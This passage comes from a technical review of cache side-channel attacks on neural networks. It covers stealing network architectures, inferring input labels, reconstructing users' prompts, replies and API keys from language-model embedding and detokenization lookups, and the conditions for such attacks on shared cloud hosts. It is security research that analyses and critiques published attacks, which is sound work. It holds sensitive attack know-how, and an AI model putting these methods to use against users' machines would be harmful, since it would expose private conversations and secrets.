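NASPY's cache trace also left out the connections between layers, which Hong and colleagues had recovered for both of their networks. The difference probably comes from the networks. In ProxylessNAS-CPU, blocks follow one another and a skip connection bypasses a whole block. The cells that Lou and colleagues studied have many internal connections, and in most cells every operation keeps the array the same size. Almost any wiring therefore gives matching sizes, so an attacker can't rule out candidate wirings by comparing sizes.

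Lou and colleagues found that someone who only wants an accurate network may not need its exact connections. They took one network's operations and settings, connected them at random in five different ways, and trained the resulting networks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, these networks were 96.44% to 96.77% accurate, compared with 96.82% for the original. On the harder CIFAR-100, they scored 80.16% to 80.95%, compared with 81.07%. Networks with both random operations and random connections averaged only 91.85% on CIFAR-10 and 72.49% on CIFAR-100.

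To recover the connections exactly, Lou and colleagues added a second attack that records the memory addresses each layer reads and writes. If one layer reads from an address that another wrote to, the two are connected. This worked for all six networks they tried. However, it requires physical access to the victim's machine, which a cache attacker does not need.

Mohammadi and colleagues describe DeepCache, which steals the architectures of networks compiled into standalone programs that run without a framework. It uses Prime+Probe and a neural network that finds the boundaries between layers. Because DeepCache needs no shared library, its results don't show whether Hong and colleagues' Flush+Reload method would work on other networks.

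## From network structure to inputs and generated text, 2018–2026

The attacks of 2018 to 2020 recovered a network's design, which does not change with its input. Hong and colleagues hypothesised that an attacker who monitors only a network's instructions cannot recover its inputs. Later, researchers used Flush+Reload to infer the labels of a victim's inputs and to read people's conversations with language models.

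### Inferring labels from execution

In a 2022 study, Wang and colleagues tried to infer the label, or category, of each input. They ran the victim network on inputs with known labels, used Flush+Reload to record its operations as they executed, and trained a classifier on the recordings. They then recorded the network processing an unknown input, and the classifier predicted its label. The method resembles DeepRecon's fingerprinting, except that the network stays the same and the input changes.

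The attacks targeted six image networks: two DenseNets, two VGGs and two MobileNets. A binary attack tested whether an input had a particular sensitive label, and a multi-class attack predicted which of all the network's labels it had. MobileNet v1 was the most vulnerable, with success rates of 99% for the binary attack and 75.6% for the multi-class one.

How informative the binary figure is depends on how common the sensitive label is. If only one input in a hundred has it, an attacker who always answers "no" is right 99% of the time. The multi-class figure is harder to reach by guessing. With ten equally common labels, for example, random guesses would be right 10% of the time.

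Some of the victims were dynamic networks, which adapt their architecture to the input, for example by skipping some layers when an image is easy to recognise. They run different operations for different inputs, so the trace depends on the input much as GnuPG's trace depended on its key.

The attack also worked on static networks, which run the same layers in the same order for every input. Wang and colleagues report this in their abstract without giving a cause. One possible cause is timing, which can vary with the input when software skips multiplications by zero. The cause matters because a leak that comes from one library's shortcuts could disappear with a different library.

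The source of the leak is clearer in a related attack on software that isn't a neural network. *Side Channel-Assisted Inference Leakage from Machine Learning-based ECG Classification* examines dynamic time warping, which compares two heart recordings by stretching one until it lines up with the other. Unlike an ordinary convolution, the program chooses how to stretch at each step, and the sequence of choices depends on the recordings. An attacker who monitored these choices with Flush+Reload inferred the recordings' labels with 84.0% success.

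### One table row for each token

A language model receives text as token numbers and first converts each number into a list of values called an embedding. The model stores these embeddings in a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary, and the software reads row t to get the embedding for token number t.

The software could get row t by matrix multiplication, multiplying the table by a vector with a 1 in position t and zeros everywhere else, but reading the row directly gives the same result with far less work. The direct read uses the same instructions for every token, but the address it reads depends on the token.

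A row of 4,096 two-byte numbers in a model's embedding table takes up 8,192 bytes, or 128 cache lines. If the attacker and victim share the physical pages that hold the table, the attacker can monitor one line in each row. A hit in row 5,000 suggests that the model has just processed token 5,000, and the attacker can look up the matching piece of text in the model's published vocabulary.

The table leaks the model's replies as well as the user's prompts. A language model writes one token at a time and looks up each new token in the table before choosing the next, so the hits for a reply arrive in the order of its words. But the model processes the tokens of a prompt together, so their hits arrive in a burst and their order reveals little about the order of the words.

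### Monitoring the whole vocabulary

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, monitored every row of the embedding table. Their attacker is an ordinary program on the victim's computer that has no administrator rights and never sends the language model a request. The attack requires the victim to look up embeddings on the CPU, though a GPU can do the rest of the work.

The attacker and victim also need to share the memory that holds the model's data. Many programs for running language models at home map the model file into memory, which lets other programs share its pages, as they can with a shared library. If the victim loads the model in another way, the attacker has to rely on page deduplication. An attacker who can map the file can already read the weights, so only the conversation remains secret.

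On a recent Intel processor, the standard version of Flush+Reload failed almost completely, producing more than 5.6 million false hits per second across 32,768 monitored rows. A prefetcher used the attacker's list of addresses to predict what to load next, and it fetched nearly every row. Gao and colleagues stopped the prefetcher from following the list by changing how the attacker stored it.

The attackers filtered the remaining errors by timing. One victim model wrote about 100 tokens per second, so genuine hits came roughly every 10 milliseconds, while false hits came at random times. (The paper gives the time per token as 10 microseconds, which doesn't fit its frequency analysis.) A gap of 20 milliseconds suggests the attacker missed a token, and a very short gap suggests a false hit.

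Gao and colleagues trained a language model to write a corrected reply from the recorded tokens and the gaps between them. A second model used that reply to put the jumbled tokens of the prompt in order. Both models learned from simulated recordings, which the researchers made by deleting and inserting tokens in existing conversations, so the attacker needed no training recordings from the victim.

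The tests covered five language models running in llama.cpp, a popular program for using such models on personal computers. The researchers measured character similarity, which is 100% for identical texts and falls with every insertion, deletion or substitution needed to turn one into the other. It averaged 94.8% for replies and 82.7% for prompts. The prompt results varied greatly with length, as these averages across the five models show:

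| Source of prompts | Average length in tokens | Character similarity |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 12 | 87% |
| UltraChat | 20 | 87% |
| SIQA | 31 | 75% |
| ChatGPT-Roles | 51 | 70% |
| SQuAD2 | 192 | 33% |

The overall figure of 82.7% matches an average that counts every prompt equally, and most prompts were short. If each of the five sources counted equally, the average would be about 70%.

Gao and colleagues also measured similarity of meaning, using another language model to compare the original and reconstructed texts. They counted a reconstruction as successful if it scored above 0.77, a threshold they chose after asking 100 people whether sample reconstructions had captured the private content of the originals. By this measure, the attack succeeded on 99.9% of prompts. In the group with the lowest character similarity (32.2%), it still succeeded on 96.4%.

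A smaller test shows how much of that success came from the cache:

| Information used to reconstruct the prompt | Character similarity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cache hits and the reply, combined by a language model | 76.2% | 99.7% |
| The reply alone, interpreted by a language model | 55.2% | 95.8% |
| Cache hits alone | 29.8% | 29.3% |

A language model given only the reply could reconstruct the prompt well enough to count as a success 95.8% of the time. Replies often restate the question, which helps explain the high rate. Cache hits from the prompt mainly improved the wording of the reconstruction, but they also recovered some rare strings, such as "freddy krueger", that were absent from the training data and that a language model would be unlikely to guess.

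The evidence for replies is stronger. Character similarity fell by only 10.3 percentage points when the researchers removed the correcting model and joined the recorded tokens together, so most of the recovered reply came from the cache.

Gao and colleagues tested the attack on ten programs for running language models, using each program's default settings and 20 sample prompts. The attack worked on all ten when the model ran on the main processor, and on nine when it used a GPU. The exception was HuggingFace Transformers, which looked up the embeddings on the GPU, where a processor-cache attack can't observe the lookups. The nine successes suggest that GPU lookup was uncommon with the software and default settings of early 2025, although Weiss and colleagues argue that it is common because a model that fits entirely in GPU memory keeps its embedding table there too.

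### Monitoring a few hundred tokens

In *Spill The Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar (2025) used the same leak but monitored only selected tokens. Their attacker checks the chosen rows in a repeating cycle. A list that is too short omits most of the victim's words, but if it is too long, a row may leave the cache before the attacker returns to it. The best compromise was around 200 tokens, less than 0.2% of a 128,000-token vocabulary.

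To test the attack on ordinary English, the researchers monitored the most common words in a collection of film dialogue while a Llama model answered questions from Quora. They recovered up to about 40% of the tokens from a single reply, but many were words such as "the", "and" and "to", which reveal little about a conversation's subject. Gao and colleagues could recover rare words because they monitored the whole vocabulary, though they had to divide the work among many threads.

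A short list is more useful against random strings. Adiletta and Sunar imagined a user who pastes an API key, a password that one program uses to access another, into a request for code. Their sample keys had 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. The model splits such a key into short pieces, and far fewer different pieces can occur in a key than in English text.

The 250 most common pieces make up 86.3% of an average key, but only 1.4% of keys contain no rarer pieces. The attacker would need to monitor 1,250 pieces to have an 83.4% chance of covering the whole key, which is far too many to check in time. The researchers therefore changed the list of monitored pieces each time the key appeared again.

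| Tokens monitored | Appearances needed for 80% of the key | Appearances needed for the whole key |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 66 |
| 100 | 4 | 33 |
| 200 | 1 | 18 |
| 300 | 1 | 12 |
| 400 | 2 | 9 |

Adiletta and Sunar write that two or three appearances of a key could bring the chance of full recovery close to 100%, but in their tests the attacker never recovered a whole key from fewer than nine appearances. If a key appeared once in the prompt and once in the generated code, an attacker would probably recover only part of it, but might be able to guess the rest if the missing part was short.

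It is also unclear why the attack worked, since the language model ran on a GPU and the attacker could monitor only the main processor's cache. The researchers "suspect" unified memory, a feature of Nvidia's software that lets the processor and GPU use the same data and keeps their copies consistent. They report no test with the feature switched off. They used llama.cpp, and Gao and colleagues found that programs of this kind usually look up embeddings on the main processor by default, which would explain the leak even if unified memory played no part.

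### Detecting when a token becomes text

Weiss and colleagues looked for a leak that doesn't require shared model data. A language model outputs token numbers, which software converts to text using a decode table. This step, called detokenization, runs on the CPU even when a GPU does everything else. The table is in the victim's private memory, so an attacker can't monitor it with Flush+Reload, but the code that reads it usually belongs to a shared library.

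The attacker uses Flush+Reload on the shared code to detect when the victim is about to decode a token, then immediately uses Prime+Probe on the 64 sets of the L1 data cache to find which sets the victim's lookup disturbs. Each lookup touches only a few cache lines, which the attacker couldn't distinguish from the processor's other activity without the Flush+Reload signal. Because the attack monitors the L1 cache, the attacker must share the victim's core through SMT.

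The Flush+Reload part is very reliable: the attacker caught 97.66% of 1.2 million simulated calls, with no false hits.

Prime+Probe gives a much less precise result, because many tokens share each cache set. Suppose the decode table is a simple list that starts at the beginning of a page, with E bytes for each token. The entry for token t then begins in this set, where the brackets mean rounding down:

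set = ⌊(t × E mod 4,096) / 64⌋

If each entry took up 32 bytes, token 1,000 would start 32,000 bytes into the table. That is 3,328 bytes into a page, and 3,328/64 = 52, so a lookup of token 1,000 would disturb set 52. Token 1,001 would use the same set, as would two tokens in each of the table's other pages. About 500 tokens would share each set with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and about 2,000 with a vocabulary of 128,000.

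A trace for one token consists of 64 read times, one per set. Weiss and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the token from a single trace, and it was right less than 1% of the time.

### From ambiguous traces to sentences

The researchers instead sorted the tokens into 64 groups with similar traces and gave each group a symbol. The attacker compares each new trace with the groups and records the symbol of the closest one, so a reply becomes a sequence of symbols. On average, about 75% of a token's test traces ended up in the correct group.

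A language model, Flan-T5-XL, then translates the symbols into text. Weiss and colleagues trained it on symbol sequences paired with the original replies. It works on segments of 32 tokens, reconstructing the first from symbols alone and each later one from symbols and the text it has just produced. An early mistake can therefore cause errors in later segments.

A choice among 64 symbols carries at most 6 bits of information, since 2⁶ = 64. Identifying one token among 32,000 takes about 15 bits if all are equally likely, but in real text they aren't. After "symptoms of anxiety and", only a few words are plausible, so the symbol only has to distinguish between those. The language model predicts which words are plausible.

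The attacker must first send requests to the same running program to learn which traces go with which tokens. In one test, 250 requests designed for this purpose achieved a success rate of over 55%, while ordinary conversation took about 7,650 requests to reach 53%. The decode table's layout changes when the program restarts, so the attacker must repeat this step after each restart.

### Results on prepared and live text

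Weiss and colleagues ran the decode function repeatedly to collect 50 traces for each token, using 30 for training and 20 for testing. For most of their tests, they took existing replies from public collections and matched each token with these traces, rather than recording a language model while it generated text.

These traces contained real measurement noise, but the method avoided some problems of a live recording, such as missed tokens. If each call has an independent 2.34% chance of being missed, about half of all 32-token segments will lack at least one token. The researchers tested the effect of such errors by randomly deleting, inserting or replacing symbols. Altering 15% of the symbols reduced the success rate from 57.5% to about 30%.

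The table shows success rates for reconstructing the first 32 tokens of replies from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Phi-3-mini has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and Llama-3 has about 128,000, which probably explains why Llama-3's replies were harder to reconstruct.

| Test | Phi-3-mini | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp, older laptop | 57.5% | 39.7% |
| llama.cpp, desktop | 61.6% | 44.5% |
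| HuggingFace, older laptop | 58.8% | 25.5% |
| HuggingFace, desktop | 55.2% | 43.0% |
| llama.cpp, newer Intel processor | 38.4% | 32.0% |
| OpenClaw, live | 30.1% | – |

Weiss and colleagues ran the live test on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can carry out tasks on a user's computer. They gave it 25,000 UltraChat prompts, recorded traces while it replied, and also did the attacker's preparation on the running system. The success rate was 30.1%, about half the 61.6% in the matching test with prepared traces. They attribute the drop to variable timing and to traces that did not line up properly with tokens. The 30.1% rate is the best estimate of how the attack would perform in practice, though the prompts came from the same collection as the training data.

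### What counts as a success

Weiss and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge the reconstructions. They describe successful reconstructions as "semantically equivalent" to the original, but their instructions to the judge were more lenient. For UltraChat, the judge had to accept a text that even partly captured the original's topic, intent, structure, style or key points.

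One original sentence was about symptoms shared by fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome, but its reconstruction was about cyanobacteria and fungi. The judge counted the reconstruction as a success, perhaps because the rest of the sentence was similar. Another accepted reconstruction changed "weight loss strategies" to "weight loss surgery".

The lenient standard may also explain why complete replies had higher success rates than their openings, since a longer text gives the judge more chances to find a shared topic. On UltraChat, the success rates for complete replies were 56.7% to 87.4%, even though errors can build up from one segment to the next.

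Exact matches are a stricter measure. Across the UltraChat tests, between 2.6% and 18.4% of first segments matched the original exactly. For complete replies, the figure never exceeded about 0.5%. The paper marks its edit-distance column "lower is better", but the values rise when the other measures improve, so they are probably mislabeled similarity scores.

The attack did better on two more specialised collections. First-segment success ranged from 34.2% to 84.7% on ChatDoctor (medical advice) and from 50.1% to 90.2% on Code-Alpaca (programming answers). Predictable wording probably helped. One printed ChatDoctor reply opens with a greeting and a stock sentence about understanding the patient's concerns, and the reconstruction matches both word for word. A language model could learn such an opening from its training data, and recovering it reveals nothing about the patient. The reconstruction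 also includes the correct diagnosis, oral thrush, but places it between two wrong ones.

The code judge was also lenient. It accepted a reconstruction that turned a program for encrypting a message into one for computing a hash, a short fingerprint from which the message can't be recovered. An attacker would learn that the user was working on cryptography but not what the program did.

### How much the language model supplied

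Weiss and colleagues partly answered this question by changing the number of symbols. The success rate was highest with 48 to 64 symbols and fell almost to zero when every token had the same symbol. The language model therefore needed information from the cache to identify the topic.

That result doesn't show which details came from the cache. The symbols may establish that a sentence is about therapy for anxiety, and the language model can then complete it with something therapists often say. In one reconstruction, the opening about effective therapies for anxiety and depression was correct, but the model then added ADHD and counselling, which were not in the original. An attacker who sees only the reconstruction can't tell which parts the model invented.

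The training data also favoured the attacker. The researchers trained the language model on one part of a text collection and tested it on another, so the training text covered the usual subjects and phrases. They report no test across different kinds of text, such as training on general conversation and testing on medical advice. An attacker targeting a real user might not know what kind of text to expect.

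Relying on a language model matters most for names, numbers and passwords, which are hard to predict from context. Gao and colleagues could recover a rare token directly because it had its own row in the table. In the detokenization attack, a rare token shares its symbol with hundreds of others, and the language model will tend to output a more common one.

### Code accesses and data accesses

The three attacks on language models get different information from code and data:

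| Attack | What the attacker monitors | What attacker and victim must share | What identifies the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | All rows of the embedding table | Pages of model data | The row that the victim read |
| Adiletta and Sunar | A few hundred rows of the embedding table | Pages of model data | The row that the victim read |
| Weiss and colleagues | The decode function's code and the L1 data cache | Pages of library code and a processor core | The cache sets that the victim's lookup disturbed, plus context |

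Flush+Reload works the same way on cache lines that hold code or data, but when a language model looks up a word, only the data line it accesses depends on the word.

Data accesses can reveal text even in the arithmetic-heavy parts of a language model. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) studied software that saves time by skipping inactive neurons, those whose output for the current token is zero. The software doesn't read the weights that would multiply those zeros, so the weights it does read depend on the text. By monitoring 100 neurons in a model's first layer, they reconstructed prompts and replies with BLEU scores above 0.95. BLEU measures how closely word sequences match, and identical texts score 1.

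Jo and colleagues' attacker controlled the host of a protected virtual machine rather than using Flush+Reload. It blocked access to selected pages of memory so that it could detect each time the victim tried to use them. This gives cleaner observations than timing a cache, but requires control of the host. They also assumed that the attacker had a copy of the original model's weights. None of these attacks on language models recovers weights that the attacker doesn't already have.

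Only the label study contradicts the 2018 hypothesis, and only if the hypothesis covers any information about an input. Wang and colleagues inferred an image's category from the network's execution but did not reconstruct the image. The embedding attacks fall outside the hypothesis because they monitor data.

The detokenization attack also uses instructions, but only to learn when the victim decodes a token. Monitoring the shared code alone would reveal how many tokens the reply contained and how quickly they came. The test that used the same symbol for every token gave the language model a similar amount of information, only the number of tokens, and the model recovered almost nothing.

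## What shared hosts and current software permit

Flush+Reload requires the attacker and victim to run on the same physical machine, use the same last-level cache and share the memory page that holds the monitored code or data. The attacker also needs a flush instruction and a precise timer, and must know which version of the library the victim runs. Researchers can arrange all of this on their own computers. When strangers use the same machine, the shared page is usually the hardest requirement to meet.

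The flush instruction and the timer seldom prevent a Flush+Reload attack. On x86 processors, a program can flush any cache line it can read. On Arm processors, such as Amazon's Graviton, the operating system controls whether ordinary programs can do this. Researchers have timed single cache accesses from ordinary containers on Google's cloud.

The other requirements depend on how people share the machine:

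| Setting | Possible attacker | Last-level cache | Page of library code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users of one operating system | Another user, or a program the victim installs | Usually shared | Shared if both load the same file |
| Containers from a common image | Another container on the host | Usually shared | Usually shared if the library is part of the common image |
| Separate virtual machines | Another customer on the host | Depends on the processor and the size of the virtual machine | Shared only if the host merges identical pages |
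| Dedicated host | Only the same customer's programs | Shared between those programs | Depends on how the customer runs them |

### Users and containers on one operating system

DeepRecon and Cache Telepathy ran the attacker and victim as ordinary programs under one operating system, the setting that suits Flush+Reload best. If an administrator installs one copy of PyTorch for everyone, all users load the same file, so they share its memory pages and run the same version.

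Many Python users install PyTorch in a private folder. Separate copies don't share pages, but the attacker can load the victim's copy if the file permissions allow it. A malicious program running under the victim's account normally has that permission.

A container packages a program with its libraries but uses the host's operating system. Container images consist of layers, and the host typically stores a layer once for all the containers that use it. If two images start from the same PyTorch layer, their containers read the same library file and usually share its pages in memory. If each image installs PyTorch in a separate step, the host stores two copies of the file and the containers don't share its pages. Hong and colleagues list containers among the possible settings for their 2020 attack, but they tested it using a virtual machine.

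Different customers of a large public cloud may not share an operating system even when they rent containers. Amazon Web Services' *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that the company's container and function services can run on Firecracker, which gives workloads their own small virtual machines. Sharing through a common image is therefore more likely inside one organisation, for example when several teams run containers on the same company server.

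### Getting onto the victim's machine

In a public cloud, the provider decides which virtual machines run on which host. Researchers in 2009 divided an attack into placement, in which the attacker gets a virtual machine onto the victim's host, and extraction, in which the attacker measures the victim. *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds* (Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) found that placement was still possible in Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. By then, providers were giving customers virtual private clouds, which separate customers' networks and make it harder to locate a victim by its network address. *A Measurement Study on Co-residence Threat inside the Cloud* (Xu, Wang and Wu, 2015) demonstrated a new placement method that also worked in virtual private clouds.

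Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024) report in *Everywhere All at Once* that placing an attacker on a victim's host has since become harder, because virtual private clouds are now common and data centres keep growing. They studied serverless computing, in which customers upload a program and the provider starts and stops copies of it on demand. On Google Cloud Run, a serverless platform, they could place attacking containers on the same hosts as a large share of a victim's containers.

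In *Bit of a Close Talker*, Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025) did the same on Microsoft's Azure Functions, using separate accounts for attacker and victim. Their attacker first studies the provider's scheduler, the software that assigns programs to servers, by calling a function repeatedly and recording which server runs it each time. A record such as 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 suggests that the scheduler tends to reuse a server before moving to another. The attacker then repeats the test with a second, identical function, and with versions that need different software packages. From the results, the attacker learns which functions will probably run on the same server as the victim's.

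One scheduler in the study, a research design called PASch, assigns functions to servers according to the largest package they need, so that a server can reuse packages it has already stored. If the largest package a victim's neural network needs is PyTorch, an attacker could request PyTorch too and have a better chance of getting the same server. Shao and colleagues point out that attackers often know which packages a company uses, because companies such as Airbnb and Netflix publish this information.

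Shao and colleagues studied only placement and did not measure a cache. They showed that a stranger can still get onto the same host as a chosen victim. Even on the same host, the two parties' programs may share no memory pages.

### Page sharing between virtual machines

Researchers noted in 2015 and again in 2020 that cloud providers generally don't merge memory pages between virtual machines.

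AWS states that EC2, its service for renting virtual machines, never shares memory pages between them, unlike hypervisors that merge identical pages to save memory. This also applies to the cheaper "burstable" machines, which can take turns using the same processor core. If AWS's description is accurate, Flush+Reload cannot work between two EC2 customers, even when they share a host and run the same version of PyTorch.

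AWS also states that two virtual machines never use the same core at the same time, and that its hypervisor clears leftover state when one replaces another on a core. This rules out attacks on the smallest caches, including Weiss and colleagues' detokenization attack, which requires sharing both a core and a memory page with the victim.

Some EC2 customers share a last-level cache. According to AWS, a virtual machine half the size of the largest on a typical two-processor Intel server fills one processor and has its cache to itself. Smaller ones may share the cache with other customers' virtual machines. On an AMD processor that gives each group of eight cores its own last-level cache, an eight-core virtual machine could fill a group. So a company that rents a whole server to run a large model is less exposed than one running a small image classifier on a few cores.

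The assurance for other providers is less direct. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) states that clouds disable deduplication across security boundaries, which makes Flush+Reload "inapplicable" there. A company that runs virtual machines on its own Linux servers can still switch deduplication on. Those machines would then share the memory that Flush+Reload requires, provided they hold identical copies of the library.

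A dedicated host runs only one customer's virtual machines, so no other customer shares the hardware. Shao and colleagues found that the cheapest dedicated hosts cost $323 a month from AWS and $444 from Azure, more than ten times the cost of running the same workload on a serverless platform. The customer's own programs can still observe each other, so a dedicated host does not protect them from a virtual machine that runs code from outside the company.

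### The 2020 claim of a practical cloud attack

Hong and colleagues place their 2020 attack on unfamiliar networks in "a practical cloud scenario". They assume the attacker rents a virtual machine on the victim's host, and they name Amazon's SageMaker and Google's AutoML as services where customers use common frameworks. However, they ran the experiment on a single computer of their own, with an Intel Xeon E3 processor and an 8 MB last-level cache.

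The paper mentions a shared library and page deduplication as general ways for an attacker and victim to share pages, but doesn't say how they came to share pages in its experiment. Two virtual machines do not normally load a library from the same file in the host's memory, so the experiment must have used deduplication or some other form of sharing. This detail determines whether the attack could work on a real cloud, because deduplication is not available on EC2.

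The paper's sources don't supply the missing evidence. Hong and colleagues cite the 2015 paper on Prime+Probe through the last-level cache for their claim that Flush+Reload is practical between virtual machines, but that paper used Prime+Probe precisely because cloud providers did not share memory. Hong and colleagues also cite studies from 2005 to 2015 for their claim that placement is easy. Later work supports this claim, at least for serverless platforms.

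The experiment therefore shows what an attacker can learn from a trace once the pages are shared, as they might be on a shared workstation or a company's own server, but not whether one cloud customer can obtain such a trace from another. Mohammadi and colleagues similarly go beyond the evidence in their survey when they present AWS and Azure as settings where attackers can probe caches to recover a network's parameters or inputs.

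### Tests on commercial clouds

The two attacks on commercial clouds that come closest to this claim both used Prime+Probe and targeted encryption. Inci and colleagues carried out the first on Amazon's EC2 in 2015. As Zhao and colleagues explain, it depended on an older cache design and on huge pages, which are memory blocks much larger than 4 KiB that make the right cache sets easier to find. It also took too long for today's short-lived serverless programs.

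Zhao and colleagues carried out the second attack on Google Cloud Run. The victim was a container that signed messages with a vulnerable version of ECDSA, a widely used signature method. Every ECDSA signature uses a fresh secret number, called a nonce, and anyone who learns enough nonce bits can calculate the signing key. The attacker sent requests to make the victim sign, and recovered a median of 81% of the nonce bits in 19 seconds on average after placement.

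Most of the difficulty was in preparing the measurement. On the most common processor in Google's data centres, the last-level cache has 57,344 sets, and the attacker doesn't know which ones the victim's secret affects. To monitor a set, the attacker needs an eviction set, a group of the attacker's own addresses that fills that cache set. The best existing method would have taken 14.6 hours to build eviction sets for the whole cache, but Cloud Run stops a program after at most an hour, and some other platforms stop it after 10 to 15 minutes.

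Zhao and colleagues reduced this to 2.4 minutes. They first used the smaller L2 cache to discard about 15 of every 16 candidate addresses, then found the useful ones by binary search. An attacker who knows where the victim's code lies within its 4 KiB page needs only 896 eviction sets, which probably explains how the complete attack could take just 19 seconds. They found the right set by looking for one that the victim used at regular intervals. This search took about six seconds and succeeded 94.1% of the time.

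The processor's last-level cache was non-inclusive, like those on the servers that Rauscher and colleagues tested, so filling it did not clear the victim's line from the private caches. Zhao and colleagues instead targeted the snoop filter, a directory in which the processor records which lines are in private caches. When the attacker fills part of this directory, the processor drops an old entry and removes the matching line from the victim's private cache. The victim must then fetch the line again, which the attacker can detect.

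*From Colocation to Exfiltration* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), a later summary, reports that cloud vendors remain sceptical that such attacks are practical. The Cloud Run result is good evidence against that view, because the attack ran alongside real neighbouring workloads, under real time limits, and against a victim in another account. It doesn't show that a similar attack would recover a neural network. Matrix multiplication also has a regular rhythm, as Cache Telepathy showed, so an attacker might find the cache sets it uses in the same way, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

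### Noise on a busy host

Zhao and colleagues also measured the background activity a cloud attacker faces. On Cloud Run, other programs accessed each set of the last-level cache 11.5 times per millisecond on average, about 40 times the rate of 0.29 on a quiet laboratory machine. The noise barely changed at night. An improved version of one standard method for building eviction sets succeeded 98.8% of the time in the laboratory, but only 56.0% of the time overall on Cloud Run and 57.2% between 3 and 5 a.m. They suggest that the provider uses fewer hosts when demand is low, so each active host stays busy.

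Public clouds rule out Flush+Reload, although it would cope with this noise much better than Prime+Probe. At 11.5 background accesses per millisecond, a Prime+Probe attacker watching one set during a 10-millisecond convolution would face about 115 accesses unrelated to the victim. A Flush+Reload attacker would not mistake these for hits, because they are to addresses other than the monitored one. They could cause an error only by pushing the monitored line out of the cache before the attacker reads it. Each set of that cache holds 11 lines, and at this rate 11 background accesses take about a millisecond. The attacker typically waits around a microsecond, so this would seldom happen.

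Another problem for Flush+Reload is that a trace mixes calls from all the programs using the same library. The same happens when one service runs several models, or several copies of one model, from a single PyTorch installation. A pooling step from one request may then appear between two convolutions from another.

As a defence, Hong and colleagues (2020) suggest running other networks on the host alongside the victim's. They argue that an attacker could then no longer reconstruct the victim's network from one query, though repeated sequences might still emerge over many queries. They report no test of this. A busy server can create the same confusion by answering several requests at once, so reconstructions from a single trace depend on the machine being unusually quiet.

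Batching inputs causes less confusion, because the network runs each layer once for the whole batch and the order of the layers remains visible. But the layers take longer, and the attacker can't convert times into layer sizes without knowing the batch size. Multithreading affects the finer detail, because the block-copying steps that Yan and colleagues counted on a single thread would overlap in the trace.

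Published success rates from quiet machines are therefore upper estimates for busy ones. Even on a machine the researchers controlled, the detokenization attack succeeded about half as often when the victim was a live assistant.

### When a GPU does the arithmetic

In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Hong and colleagues write that their attack is "not fundamentally different for GPUs", though they report no recording from a GPU. They argue, as they did in 2018, that the network calls the same function on the main processor with or without a GPU, so the attacker can still detect the call. They expect the timings to change but remain proportional to layer size, so the attacker would only need new timing tables.

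The argument about order is sound for a framework that runs one operation at a time, as PyTorch does by default. The main processor still dispatches each convolution, ReLU and pooling step in turn, so the attacker can recover their order. The argument about timing is much weaker because when PyTorch sends work to an Nvidia GPU, the function on the main processor normally queues the work and returns immediately. The processor then moves on to the next layer while the GPU is still working on an earlier one.

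Suppose a network has two convolutions, one that takes the GPU 50 microseconds and another that takes 5,000. If the processor needs 10 microseconds to queue each one, the attacker sees calls about 10 microseconds apart and can't tell from their timing which convolution takes longer. The processor has to wait for the GPU only when it needs a result, for example to copy the final output back to main memory. The attacker may be able to time the whole inference, but not the individual layers. Software can force the processor to wait after every layer, but this slows the network and is mainly useful for debugging.

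The attacker also loses the matrix multiplication counts, because a GPU uses its own routines and their instructions never enter the main processor's cache.

Of the three kinds of evidence used in the 2020 attack, only the order of operations is still available. This is roughly what DeepRecon recorded, and it would be enough to recognise many published networks but not to determine the layer sizes of a new one. Cache Telepathy, which relies on matrix multiplication, would recover nothing. Liu and colleagues classify all three attacks as attacks on CPUs.

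### Compiled models and recorded graphs

Software that prepares a network in advance can hide even the order of its operations. PyTorch 2.0 introduced a compiler that combines, or fuses, some of a network's operations. It can turn a batch normalisation, a ReLU and an addition into one new function that reads the data once and applies all three steps. This saves time because the processor or GPU doesn't have to write out and reload the intermediate results.

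An attacker who monitors PyTorch's standard ReLU function would record nothing when the fused version runs. The compiler generates the fused function for the particular network and usually stores it outside PyTorch's library file, separately for each user, so the attacker has no shared page to monitor. But the compiler often leaves convolutions and large matrix multiplications to existing libraries, so a trace from the main processor could still contain those operations but would lack much of what happens between them.

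Recorded GPU graphs remove more of what an attacker can observe. With Nvidia's CUDA Graphs, a program records a series of GPU operations once and can then repeat the whole series with a single command. During repeats, the main processor doesn't call PyTorch's function for each layer, so an attacker monitoring those functions would see no separate layers, even on a machine with little other activity. Language-model servers often use this feature because a model runs the same series of short operations for every token, and the time spent launching them one by one adds up.

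PyTorch makes the recording by running the network's operations in order on the main processor. An attacker already on the machine when the service starts could still observe this, but would have only a few chances instead of one with every request. A service may also keep several recordings for different batch sizes, or leave parts of the network outside the graph.

None of this prevents the attacks on embedding tables, as long as the software looks up tokens on the main processor.

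### Networks compiled into standalone programs

Some compilers turn a network into a standalone program that doesn't need a framework. Liu and colleagues studied two such compilers, TVM and Glow, in their 2024 work on DeepCache. They report that Amazon and Meta use deep learning compilers to run networks on Intel processors.

When the compiler generates the code for each layer and places it inside the program, Flush+Reload has nothing to monitor, because there is no shared PyTorch or OpenBLAS function. Liu and colleagues add that page deduplication doesn't help the attacker, because no one else has pages with the same contents. This assumes that the attacker has no copy of the program, but an attacker with a copy could study the network directly and would hardly need a cache attack.

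DeepCache therefore uses Prime+Probe. It exploits the way compilers arrange a layer's arithmetic to use the cache efficiently. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a convolution has 128 input channels and 256 output channels. The compiler divides the input channels into 16 groups of eight and the output channels into eight groups of 32, then generates nested loops to process the groups. A layer with different settings would get different groups and loops. The running program uses the cache in a repeating pattern, and the pattern and the number of repetitions provide clues about the layer.

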